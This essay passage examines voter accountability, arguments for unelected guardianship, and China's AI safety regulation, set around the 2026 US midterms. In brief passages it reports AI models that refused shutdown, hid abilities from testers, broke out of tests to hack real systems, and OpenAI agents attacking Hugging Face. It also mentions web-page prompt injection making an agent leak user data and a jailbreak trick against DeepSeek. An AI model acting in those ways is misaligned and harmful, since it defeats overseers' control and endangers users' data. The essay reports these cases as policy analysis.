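Polls on how much AI mattered in the election gave very different results depending on the question. In the NBC exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. In an October poll by *The New York Times* and Siena, cited by the Cato Institute, fewer than 1 percent named AI and data centres as the issue that would decide their vote. The results are compatible because a voter can call several issues major factors but name only one as the most important.

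The exit poll also asked about AI and data centres together, so it can't show how many people were thinking about dangerous models. Local ballots give a better idea of what moved voters. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* relays a count of 47 ballot measures nationwide, of which 44 went against data centres and one in favour, with two undecided. In Piqua, Ohio, voters banned data centres by two to one and quickly held officials accountable, removing three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved one for Meta a year earlier.

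Their reasons had little to do with catastrophe. WVXU's reporter found Ohioans worried about electricity bills, noise, water and secretive officials. When the August survey asked Americans to explain their views of data centres in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent the cost of utilities. Only 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or the industry. Fear of losing jobs may also contribute to the anger. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads a safety group, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent people's fear of being replaced by AI.

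Local bans on data centres also do little to make AI safer, since a company can build elsewhere. The Cato Institute, which favours light regulation, notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia. A shortage of sites might slow AI development somewhat, but it would slow careful and careless developers alike.

Many votes were not about AI. Adam Kovacevich, who leads a technology policy group, called the election "a referendum on Trump and his economy". Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that data centres mattered a great deal, but concedes that crediting such a lopsided result to a single issue would be silly. It also mentions an analysis posted on social media in which Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising did worse than those who didn't. This is weak evidence, because candidates in difficult races may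 have been the most likely to run such ads.

Congress seems to have taken up consumers' energy costs before AI safety. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that on 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect consumers from the energy costs of data centres. Congress has held no comparable vote on the safety of frontier models.

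### Late, badly or not yet tested

Accountability has produced disclosure laws, but late. The states turned a widely shared wish for disclosure into law within about two years, after a veto in California and a retreat in New York, and the events of 2026 have pushed California's governor to ask for more. Research on disasters would predict a worse result than late action, but California's reporting thresholds were still too high to cover the first serious attacks by AI agents.

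Accountability worked badly at the federal level until the midterms. Large majorities of voters wanted AI rules, but the administration tried to remove existing ones. Voters had enough influence to stop Congress from overriding the states, but not enough to make it pass its own law.

The election has already changed one bill. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new FRONTIER Act that would override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues report that it would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety. These are early steps, and some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special committee on AI that might take over part of their work. The opportunity for safety policy is also partly luck,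 because voters angry about prices gave power to a party that favours more regulation.

Elections have not yet tested whether voters will support prevention that requires a sacrifice from them, such as a long wait for useful AI products. William Lawrence, a new Democratic member of Congress from Michigan, called for a pause on AI development, but he campaigned mainly against local data centres. The new Congress will provide a fairer test. To pass a frontier safety law, the Democrats need at least four Republican senators and either the president's consent or enough votes in both chambers to override his veto. If they don't try, or settle for cheaper electricity, it will be hard to keep arguing that American accountability is merely slow to produce preventive AI policy.

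## The case for authority that does not answer to the public

Elected governments have been slow to act on AI dangers, and voters seldom reward prevention. Many writers over the years have argued that weaknesses like these are a reason to give responsibility for survival to people voters cannot remove.

In the *Republic*, Plato compares a democratic city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm. None of them has learned to navigate, and they call the one man who can a useless stargazer. Plato would instead give power to guardians, whom the city would select for ability and train in mathematics, philosophy and public office until they were 50. They would have no private property or families of their own, so they would have little to gain from misrule.

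Thomas Hobbes asked less of a ruler than Plato did. In *Leviathan* (1651), which he wrote during the English civil wars, people who fear one another agree to obey a sovereign, who promises them nothing in return and so can't break the agreement. The sovereign can be an assembly and need not be wise, but nobody may divide or revoke its power, because that would lead back to war. Subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them. Applied to AI, Plato's argument supports rule by people who understand the technology, while Hobbes's supports any authority that can stop every developer.

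### Environmental writers who doubted democracy

Both arguments returned in the 1970s, when environmental damage seemed to require sacrifices that voters would refuse. In *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974), the economist Robert Heilbroner expected that only governments able to command obedience could get their people through overpopulation, pollution and the threat of nuclear war, though he disliked this conclusion. The political scientist William Ophuls argued in *Ecology and the Politics of Scarcity* (1977) that people pursuing their own interests would ruin the resources they shared, and that a society close to its ecological limits might need a class of expert "mandarins" to run it. In *The Climate Change Challenge and the Failure of Democracy* (2007), David Shearman and Joseph Wayne Smith went further and proposed government by a specially trained elite.

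Shen (2024), in *Can Autocracy Handle Climate Change?*, sets out the reasoning behind such views. Cutting emissions benefits the whole world but imposes costs on particular industries and places, which resist. A government that concentrates decisions in a few agencies can overrule them and move people and money quickly. Shen quotes the scientist James Lovelock, who said in 2010, "It may be necessary to put democracy on hold for a while." AI safety likewise has global benefits and concentrated costs.

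Other writers described authoritarian environmental policy without campaigning for it. The political scientist Mark Beeson thought in 2010 that authoritarian regimes might respond to environmental pressure better than some of Asia's democracies, and called this possibility dispiriting. In *Coming to Terms with the Authoritarian Alternative* (2017), he adds that such regimes could last even if they managed the environment no better. He quotes the political scientist Bruce Gilley's definition of authoritarian environmentalism, in which a few executive agencies, run by "capable and uncorrupt elites", hold power. Critics of guardianship most doubt the assumption that the elites will be capable and uncorrupt. Gilley himself found, in *Authoritarian Environmentalism and China's Response to Climate Change* (2012), that this approach was better at producing policies than results.

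### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Environmental damage builds up over decades, which gives even slow governments some time to respond. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers technologies that might not allow that time. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

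Nuclear weapons require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. In his scenario, a ban on physics research would have failed, because scientists would have guessed the secret, leaked it or rediscovered it abroad. Governments would have begun confiscating glass and batteries only after several cities had burned.

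His argument then runs as follows.

1. States today cannot reliably stop individuals from carrying out illegal acts. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.
2. If technology keeps advancing under these conditions, it may at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. By devastation Bostrom means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.
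3. Slowing dangerous research and changing people's motives would help only a little. Halving the number of people who want mass destruction might cut the risk from them by just 5 or 10 percent, since for some weapons one person would be enough.
4. General protection therefore requires extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance.

The policing would have to be so effective because even a small failure rate would let some people succeed. Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million may be beyond deterrence, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If police stopped 99.9 percent of them, at least eight would still succeed.

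To illustrate what this might take, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones. AI software analyses the recordings and alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. It would take years to build, whereas a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, so governments would need to have it ready in advance.

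Domestic surveillance would not solve every problem. Bostrom mentions a race to build superintelligence, in which the leading developer must either launch an unsafe system or let a more reckless competitor overtake it. When the competitors are states, only an authority above them can stop the race. Stronger domestic control might make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that could tax and conscript their people efficiently.

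Readers often take the paper as a plea for a world police state, but Bostrom commits himself to much less.

| Claim | Bostrom's position |
|---|---|
| The urn contains a black ball | An open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it doesn't |
| General protection would require far stronger policing and global governance | He asserts this |
| The danger is a reason to build them | He asserts this, and says the reason is as strong as the hypothesis is likely |
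| Building them would be right, all things considered | He leaves this open and says almost nothing about the drawbacks |
| The authorities should not answer to the public | He does not claim this |

Bostrom concludes that strong government is needed, but not that it must be unaccountable. The policing he has in mind would suppress acts that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose, so an elected government would have good reason to provide it. He also suggests designing surveillance so that several independent parties must agree before anyone can use it. But his hypothesis doesn't require legitimacy. Under it, a dominant superpower could impose a scheme on everyone else. He says a country that refused the necessary surveillance on constitutional privacy grounds would be comparable to a failed state that shelters terrorists.

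Bostrom expects the public to support drastic measures after a few cities have been destroyed, but fears that without such clear evidence the will to act "may never materialize". A supporter of guardianship can use this to complete the case. If voters will not build protection before a disaster, and the first disaster could leave no chance to build it afterwards, then somebody must build it without them. The disaster research on voters and preparedness makes this a serious argument.

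Such authority also carries a risk as large as the one it addresses. Bostrom acknowledges that better social control would help despots put down rebellions, and that a world government committed to a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. How much power to hand over depends on how likely a black ball is and how likely permanent tyranny is, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

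### China's campaign against air pollution

China's cleanup of its air is the best precedent for the authoritarian case. After weeks of heavy smog in Beijing in January 2013, the government ordered the region around the capital to cut fine particles by a quarter within about four years. Beijing's average fell from roughly 90 micrograms per cubic metre in 2013 to 58 in 2017. Researchers at the University of Chicago estimate that particle pollution across China fell by about 40 percent between 2013 and 2020, enough to lengthen the average life by about two years if the reduction lasts. The United States took several decades to make a similar cut after its Clean Air Act of 1970, and Delhi, the capital of the world's largest democracy, still has some of the worst air of any big city.

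The campaign nevertheless began late, because authority of this kind works only on problems its leaders care about. Shen dates the leadership's serious attention to the environment to 2012. Before that, local officials often sacrificed environmental targets to goals that mattered more for their promotion.

Public anger helped make China's leaders care about pollution. *Authoritarian Environmentalism 2.0* (Xiang and Lo, 2024) cites a Chinese Academy of Social Sciences report that pollution contributed to half of the country's protests of more than 10,000 people between 2000 and 2013. From 2008, the American embassy in Beijing also published hourly pollution measurements that contradicted the official ones. China's leaders responded to the demonstrations and independent data much as an elected government might have, but they later removed some of that pressure. In 2015, censors took down *Under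 the Dome*, a smog documentary by the journalist Chai Jing, after it had drawn well over 100 million views within days.

Beijing also had trouble finding out what local officials were doing. Shen borrows a distinction from research on the US Congress between "police patrols", in which a government sends its own inspectors to find violations, and "fire alarms", in which it waits for citizens, journalists and campaigners to complain. Fire alarms require few government resources, but people in autocracies have more reason to be afraid to complain. China relied on patrols. In the first wave of surprise inspections, the authorities penalised 29,000 companies and fined them about $224 million in total, or less than $8,000 each on average. Inspectors interviewed 18,448 officials and held 18,199 of them to account, while the authorities detained 1,527 people. Shen judges that repeated inspections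 of this kind have reduced evasion for longer than earlier campaigns did.

Automatic monitors also helped. Michael Greenstone and colleagues found in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022) that reported levels of larger particles rose by about 35 percent when automatic monitors replaced ones that local officials could manipulate. Even then, officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton into some monitors to lower the readings. Carbon emissions, which nobody can see or smell, have been harder to check. Shen reports that firms hired to verify companies' emissions data for the national carbon market, which opened in 2021, knowingly helped fabricate it.

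Some of the people harmed had no way to object. In the winter of 2017, officials removed coal stoves from homes in northern China before enough gas had arrived to replace them. Families went cold, and some schoolchildren in Hebei province had lessons outdoors because it was warmer in the sun. The environment ministry then allowed coal again. Beeson notes that the government moved some polluting industries to regions where complaints mattered less. *Modernisation, Authoritarianism, and the Environment* describes similar problems with the canals that carry water from southern China to the north, a technocratic project that caused serious social, economic and environmental harm.

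The campaign still succeeded, which is evidence against the view that only elected governments can protect their people from pollution. It is weaker support for authoritarian control of AI, because by 2013 scientists could measure fine particles, everyone in Beijing could see the smog, and engineers knew how to clean a power station's exhaust. Shen argues that turning policy into results depends more on a country's technical knowledge and level of development than on its type of government.

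### Covid-19 from silence to sudden exit

China's handling of Covid-19 shows both the strengths and the weaknesses of unaccountable authority. Police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor for warning his colleagues, and officials there insisted into January 2020 that they had no clear evidence of the virus spreading between people. On 14 January the country's top health official privately told provincial officials that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS in 2003, according to documents later obtained by the Associated Press. The public learned six days later that the virus was spreading between people. Wuhan's mayor afterwards said he had needed permission from higher authorities to release information.

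Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated in *Effect of Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions to Contain COVID-19 in China* (2020) that China would have had 66 percent fewer cases by the end of February if the government had acted a week earlier, and 95 percent fewer if it had acted three weeks earlier.

Once the leadership acted, it acted on a scale that few governments could match. It closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, on 23 January, and within a few months had nearly eliminated the virus nationwide. By early December 2022 China had reported fewer than 6,000 deaths from Covid-19, while the United States, with a quarter of China's population, had reported more than a million. China's figures omit some deaths, but until 2022 most Chinese people had lived with far less infection than most Americans.

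The policy stopped being useful when the Omicron variant arrived, which spread too easily for lockdowns to contain without intolerable harm. In spring 2022, many of Shanghai's 25 million residents struggled to get food while confined to their homes. The government had staked its prestige on eliminating the virus and kept spending heavily on mass testing, but it did not use the time to protect the old. In November 2022, only about 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster. Protests broke out in several cities that month after a fire in a locked-down area killed ten people. On 7 December, the government dropped most of its restrictions, at the start of winter and with little preparation.

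Officials eventually acknowledged about 80,000 hospital deaths during the wave that followed. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Hong Xiao and colleagues, 2023) used university death notices and internet searches to estimate 1.87 million extra deaths in two months among people aged 30 and over, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 4.4 million.

Even the central estimate is about 1.3 deaths per 1,000 people, compared with more than 3 per 1,000 in the United States by that point in the pandemic. Judged by deaths alone, China probably did better than the United States despite its disastrous exit from zero-COVID. But it did worse than New Zealand, which also kept the virus out, vaccinated about 90 percent of eligible people before letting it in, and had hardly any more deaths during the pandemic than in normal years. New Zealand's voters gave the governing party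 an outright majority in October 2020, when its main achievement was preventing a disaster. They could see what was happening in other countries on the news every night, which may explain why they rewarded prevention when American voters usually don't.

### Dahl's argument about nuclear weapons

The political scientist Robert Dahl, the most careful critic of guardianship, or rule by experts, chose nuclear weapons as the hardest case for democracy. In a 1953 essay quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2016), he conceded that democratic processes did not "operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy". In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship*, Dahl (1985) asked whether rule by experts would be any better.

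Guardians would need to know what is right, know how to achieve it, and have the virtue to pursue it instead of their own advantage. Dahl argues that nuclear experts are not morally qualified, because their training has nothing to do with morality. Knowing physics doesn't equip anyone to judge whether threatening to kill millions of civilians is a permissible way to prevent a war, or when surrender would be better than fighting on. Years of planning for nuclear war might even dull a person's conscience.

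Their technical knowledge is also narrower than it looks. American planners put several warheads on each missile. Critics predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same and make arms control harder, and both predictions came true. As late as 1982, the warning centre of the North American air defence command had no reliable emergency power supply. A briefcase with the codes for ordering a nuclear attack accompanied every president, but the official long in charge of it said that no president could open it or kept up with its contents. Dahl concludes that common sense, such as the belief that whatever can go wrong will, often beats specialist planning.

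His best argument concerns choices between risks. He imagines one strategy that would probably prevent nuclear war for good but would kill nearly every American if it failed, and another that is more likely to fail but would kill about a quarter of the population if it did. Suppose the chances of failure are 10 percent and 40 percent. The expected death toll is then about 10 percent of the population under either strategy. An expert can calculate that, but the calculation doesn't show whether a country should accept a higher chance of war to avoid the possibility of losing nearly everyone. Decisions about advanced AI involve the same kind of choice whenever developing it more slowly means more certain but smaller losses, such as diseases that go uncured for longer.

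Dahl's examples of incompetence support his case less than he suggests, because they all come from an elected government. They show that experts make mistakes and that voters did nothing to prevent them. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, by van Buuren, concludes that no existing view of what nuclear strategy requires is sufficiently compatible with democracy. On nuclear strategy, democracies have lived under something close to guardianship for about eighty years.

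It is disputed whether leaving nuclear policy to guardians has worked. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Bostrom cites one estimate that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war during the Cold War, but also notes that Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the danger was always very low. If survival was mostly luck, the record gives little reason to trust either the guardians or the democracies that left the policy to them.

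### Choosing, informing and correcting guardians

Dahl points out that no regime has found a satisfactory way to identify and train good guardians, or to remove bad ones. Voters also choose badly, but they can remove the leaders they elect. Whether that makes up for their bad choices depends on how well each system chooses leaders.

Suppose half of all leaders are careful about AI. If voters keep careful leaders for eight years and careless ones for four, careful leaders govern two thirds of the time. If autocrats all rule for 20 years, careful ones govern only half the time. A ruling party that chose careful leaders 80% of the time would do better than the voters, but each careless leader would still rule for 20 years instead of four, which is a long time in the development of AI. The reply to guardianship is therefore strong only if voters can recognise carelessness and such parties don't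 choose leaders much better than voters do.

Dahl observed that even a wise ruler may go wrong because power distorts the information that reaches him. China's automatic monitors suggest that technology can solve part of this problem, and an autocracy could similarly install devices in data centres to record how developers use their chips. Such devices would help the ruler check on his subordinates but would not reveal errors in his own policy, which China's leaders most needed to know about in 2022.

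Mistaken policies can then last for decades. China's one-child policy is an example of rule by experts. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh describes in *Just One Child* (2008) how Song Jian, a missile scientist, persuaded the leadership in 1980 with population models he had brought back from Europe, where the 1970s fears of ecological collapse had influenced them. Few people could challenge his mathematics. Officials enforced the policy partly through compulsory abortions and sterilisations. In the early 1990s, births fell below the level needed to replace the population, but the policy lasted until the end of 2015.

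Unaccountable governments can change course faster than democracies, as China did when it abandoned its zero-COVID policy in December 2022, but they have less reason to. Leaders who claim the right to rule because they know best endanger themselves by admitting an error. In a democracy, the opposition gains by pointing out the government's errors and can reverse them if it wins an election.

Dahl adds that a free people can learn from its mistakes, but nobody would be left to learn from an AI disaster that caused human extinction. For that danger, his better argument is the more cautious one that when the outcome is uncertain, we should choose the system whose failures are least terrible. He thought the twentieth century had shown that guardianship's failures were worse. Supporters of strong central control can answer that a democracy that failed to prevent human extinction would have failed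 worse than any tyrant. That answer works only if guardians would lower the risk of extinction, and neither pollution nor Covid-19 provides evidence on whether they would.

### A right to a say in shared risks

Some critics would reject guardians even if they kept everyone safe. A surgeon knows more than her patient about the dangers of an operation, but the patient decides whether to have it, because it is his life. By the same reasoning, experts can estimate the risk from an AI system without being entitled to accept it for everyone. People can't individually refuse a worldwide risk the way a patient can refuse surgery, so the nearest equivalent is an equal say in a collective decision. Dahl similarly argues that under ideal guardians, only the guardians would be free to help make the laws they live under.

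Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy* cites the nuclear policy writer Kennette Benedict's warning that citizens of democracies often behave as if guardianship were already the rule, voting every few years and leaving policy to officials. Lazar and Pascal fear that AI will make this much more tempting. They cite decades of evidence that people supervising automated processes fail to step in at critical moments. A public that handed decisions to a highly capable AI system might keep the formal right to overrule it but never use that right. Lazar and Pascal would want a well-funded public developer working alongside the private ones, so that investors don't decide questions such as which data to train on.

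In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan disputes the right to an equal vote, arguing that a vote is power over other people rather than control over one's own life. He compares an ignorant electorate to a jury that ignores the evidence, and thinks people have a right not to be subject to the decisions of either. He considers alternatives such as extra votes for people who pass a test of political knowledge, or a council of well-informed citizens that could veto laws. These are far milder than dictatorship, since many people would still vote and basic freedoms would remain.

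Brennan's demand for competence is reasonable, but it also applies to guardians, who are harder to test. Whoever writes the exam can favour their own side. Lundgren and Tallberg's survey also showed that well-educated professionals are not necessarily more cautious about AI.

The political theorist Daniel Bell defends a more ambitious alternative in *The China Model* (2015). He would keep elections for village and local government, where voters know the candidates, and choose national leaders by examination and their record in lower office. Beeson quotes his prediction that China could become a model for others if it continued to "meritocratize" and avoided the bad policies that ignorant voters cause. Bell admits that such a system is prone to corruption, can become rigid and may struggle to justify itself to those it excludes. The system also depends on leaders giving up power on schedule.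 China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018, and nobody outside the leadership could prevent it.

Bell also objects that elections give no vote to many of the people a policy affects, including foreigners and future generations. This is a serious problem for anyone who bases democracy on a right to a say in shared risks. Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population, so if an American laboratory endangers everyone, about 96 percent of the people at risk can't vote for the government that regulates it. They would have no more say in a vote in Washington to accept the risk than in a decision by the Politburo in Beijing.

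Unaccountable rulers have no better claim to speak for these people, and they exclude their own citizens as well. But the principle requires more than national elections. It also supports treaties and a right for foreign governments to inspect systems that could harm their people. Without that right, those governments depend on a company's goodwill, as Australia's parliament did when it questioned OpenAI.

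### Independent agencies

A familiar compromise between guardianship and daily political control is for elected bodies to create an agency, give it a goal, appoint its leaders for fixed terms and let it work without instructions. This differs from guardianship because, in Dahl's terms, the legislature has delegated its authority rather than given it away, and can take it back. People who have handed all authority to guardians can recover it only by revolution.

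An agency can be accountable without consulting the public on each decision. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* distinguishes direct accountability, in which officials explain themselves publicly, from indirect accountability, in which they open their records to auditors who act for the public. Indirect accountability suits AI test results that are too dangerous to publish.

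Central banks are the best-known example. Politicians facing an election are tempted to lower interest rates, which brings jobs quickly and inflation later. Governors of the US Federal Reserve therefore serve terms of up to 14 years, and the law lets a president dismiss them only for cause. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993) that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no less growth. Part of the link may run the other way, because countries where people hate inflation are more likely to make their central banks independent.

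Independence didn't prevent the Federal Reserve from making large errors. It had the power from 1994 to restrict abusive mortgage lending but adopted strong rules only in 2008, after the housing market had collapsed. In 2021 its officials called rising inflation transitory, but inflation reached 9.1 percent by June 2022. The law also doesn't always stop politicians from interfering. Richard Nixon pressed the Fed's chairman to keep interest rates low before the 1972 election, and in 2025 Donald Trump tried to dismiss one of its governors, Lisa Cook, who sued to keep her post.

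Nuclear regulators are closer to what AI would need, but they have failed by being both too lenient and too strict. In 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspected dangerous cracks at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant where an earlier incident had gone unheeded before Three Mile Island. It drafted an order to shut the reactor by the end of the year, then let the owner run it until February. Workers soon found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The agency's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had influenced the delay. Industry critics, however, complain that slow and expensive licensing has kept new reactors from being built. In 2024 Congress told the agency to rewrite its mission to avoid restricting nuclear power unnecessarily.

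Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear energy. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, an investigation commissioned by parliament blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the plant's owner. Parliament acted too late to prevent the accident, but it was able to expose the regulator's failures and replace it with an independent agency in 2012.

An AI safety agency would be harder to judge than a central bank. Anyone can compare inflation with a 2 percent target, but years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the agency is doing its job. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislatures should delegate only where they can state a clear goal and society has broadly settled what it wants, and should keep major choices about values for themselves. By that standard, an agency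 could set tests for dangerous abilities, inspect laboratories and investigate accidents, but it should not decide whether a country builds superintelligence at all.

Emergency powers are the hardest to delegate, because an agency may have to act before the legislature can meet. The Roman Republic appointed dictators in a crisis but limited them to six months, and the limit held for centuries until Sulla and Caesar took the office without it. The shutdown power that California's governor has proposed could have a much shorter limit. A regulator could stop a dangerous model within hours, but the order would lapse after a few weeks unless a court or the legislature renewed it.

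## China's record on AI safety

China is the closest thing to a direct test of how a government without competitive elections handles AI safety. Its companies build some of the world's strongest models, and its government began regulating chatbots in 2023, two years before California passed Senate Bill 53.

### Why an unelected government might act

China's ruling party tolerates no rival centre of power, so it has its own reason to worry about AI that nobody controls. China's first national framework for AI safety, from September 2024, warned that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters. *AI Safety in China #20*, from Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, summarises a 2025 essay on national security that warned AI could reshape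 "global power structures, and social governance models". An AI takeover would threaten both rulers and the public. But fear of losing control also gives rulers a reason to want AI that obeys them completely, which would protect them from their own citizens as well as from accidents.

The Party also justifies its rule by its performance. An AI disaster would hurt its standing, but so would a stagnant economy. In 2023 the government put caution ahead of growth for a while, and Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, finished its rules. Since early 2026 the government has pushed AI into every industry, and it has not adopted a general slowdown.

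Scientists have urged caution too. In early 2025, leading institutions launched the China AI Safety & Development Association, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) finds that the association brings together leading experts but faces obstacles to gaining influence. Academic debate seems to have had limited influence on policy, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. If the government ignores their advice, scientists can't take their case to an opposition party or a free newspaper.

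The lack of such outlets may push the government towards prevention. If families can't complain effectively about a chatbot that harmed their child, their anger may lead to unrest, which the Party fears more than criticism. The Party therefore has reason to create its own ways to hear about problems. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Law Revision Progresses With Expected Hike In Penalties* lists six channels through which companies and individuals can report cybersecurity incidents, including a hotline and a WeChat account.

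The government also warns the public about AI risks when it chooses to. In March 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the national cybersecurity response team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, leak its users' data. The Ministry of State Security followed with a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which drew over a million views on one social network. These warnings were useful, but they concerned someone else's software, so they are weak evidence that the state would publicise a failure of its own.

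### What the rules require

*AI Policy in China* (Ng, 2024) sorts Chinese policy into layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards. The measures that most directly address catastrophic risk are mostly in the voluntary layers.

| Measure | What it asks of companies | Force | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and testing, since August 2023 | Assess and register chatbots and similar services that could influence public opinion | Binding | Both, but especially the regime |
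| Content labels, since September 2025 | Mark AI-made content visibly and in the file's hidden data | Binding | Both |
| Cybersecurity incident reports, since November 2025 | Tell the authorities within one to four hours | Binding | Both |
| Human-like AI services, since July 2026 | Offer no virtual partners to minors, among other duties | Binding | Mainly the public |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Be able to detect, block and undo improper behaviour, and leave final decisions to users | Official policy; a mandatory standard is in preparation | Both |
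| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Follow guidance on risks from faulty data to loss of human control | Voluntary | Both |

The duty to register depends on a service's political reach, not on the model's capability. It covers services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for social mobilisation. The 2023 rules forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, discriminates or violates privacy. They exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China. OpenAI's agents were in internal testing when they attacked Hugging Face. A Chinese laboratory running the same test would not have had to register the model first under these rules, although other laws forbid hacking.

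A 2024 technical standard requires developers to prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a random sample. Another set of questions checks that the model doesn't refuse everything about sensitive subjects such as China's political system. A 5 percent failure rate may be tolerable for embarrassing answers, but it is far too high for instructions on making a pathogen. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64 percent chance of getting an answer.

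Labels on AI-generated content protect people from fraudsters who fake a relative's voice, and hidden labels also help the authorities trace forbidden videos. The rules on human-like services are the clearest case of protection for the public. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports the ban on virtual partners for children, though regulators dropped some duties from their draft. China was not the first to regulate such services. A California law on companion chatbots, which requires a plan for users who talk about suicide, took effect in January 2026.

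The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the document most concerned with advanced AI. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, wrote it under the internet regulator's guidance. The framework describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test and hacked real systems to improve their scores. It also warns that AI may improve itself faster than people can foresee or control. Western safety researchers worry about the same dangers. Yet the framework makes innovation the "first task" of governance, and on catastrophic risk it asks only for research into norms that everyone could accept.

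The same document lists foreign export controls that cut off China's chip supply as an AI safety risk. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, notes that the document also covers threats to the state's ideological security and "cognitive warfare". The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so one policy can cover AI models that escape human control, stolen passwords and speech that mocks the leadership. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, likewise describes the previous version as protecting national security, social stability and human survival together.

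The framework is voluntary, but Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), expects regulators to use it as a benchmark. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that the previous version might preview technical standards and possibly regulations, and the agent standard now in preparation fits that prediction. China currently imposes no binding duty aimed specifically at catastrophic risk from frontier models. The clause on AI in its revised Cybersecurity Law created no new obligations, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, and experts were still circulating drafts of a general AI law in October 2026.

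One reason may be that influential advisers consider the danger remote. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report from a major state-affiliated think tank. The think tank acknowledges the risk of losing control of AI but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority because it thinks this is unlikely to happen soon. Officials sounded more worried by September 2026, when Wang Lihong of the internet regulator called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems.

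### What Chinese laboratories publish

Some Chinese laboratories publish serious safety tests. The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote a framework for managing frontier risks with Concordia AI in 2025 and used it to sort leading models into green, yellow and red risk zones. No model reached red. Most were yellow for their ability to persuade and manipulate people, and the testers could not rule out yellow for most models on biological and chemical risks. DeepSeek added safety results to its paper on the R1 model, which *Nature* published that September, eight months after the model's release.

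Independent assessments have mostly been unfavourable. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. The centre belongs to a government that competes with China, and DeepSeek has since released newer models. But the Chinese think tank that ranked loss of control so low also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking. Its finding is more persuasive because it had no reason to make Chinese models look bad.

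AI companies' safety ratings vary within the United States as well as between the United States and China. In its December 2025 safety index, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba about a D. The American companies Meta and xAI received similar grades to the Chinese companies. The institute rewards companies for publishing their own safety policies, which may count against Chinese companies that deal with a regulator privately.

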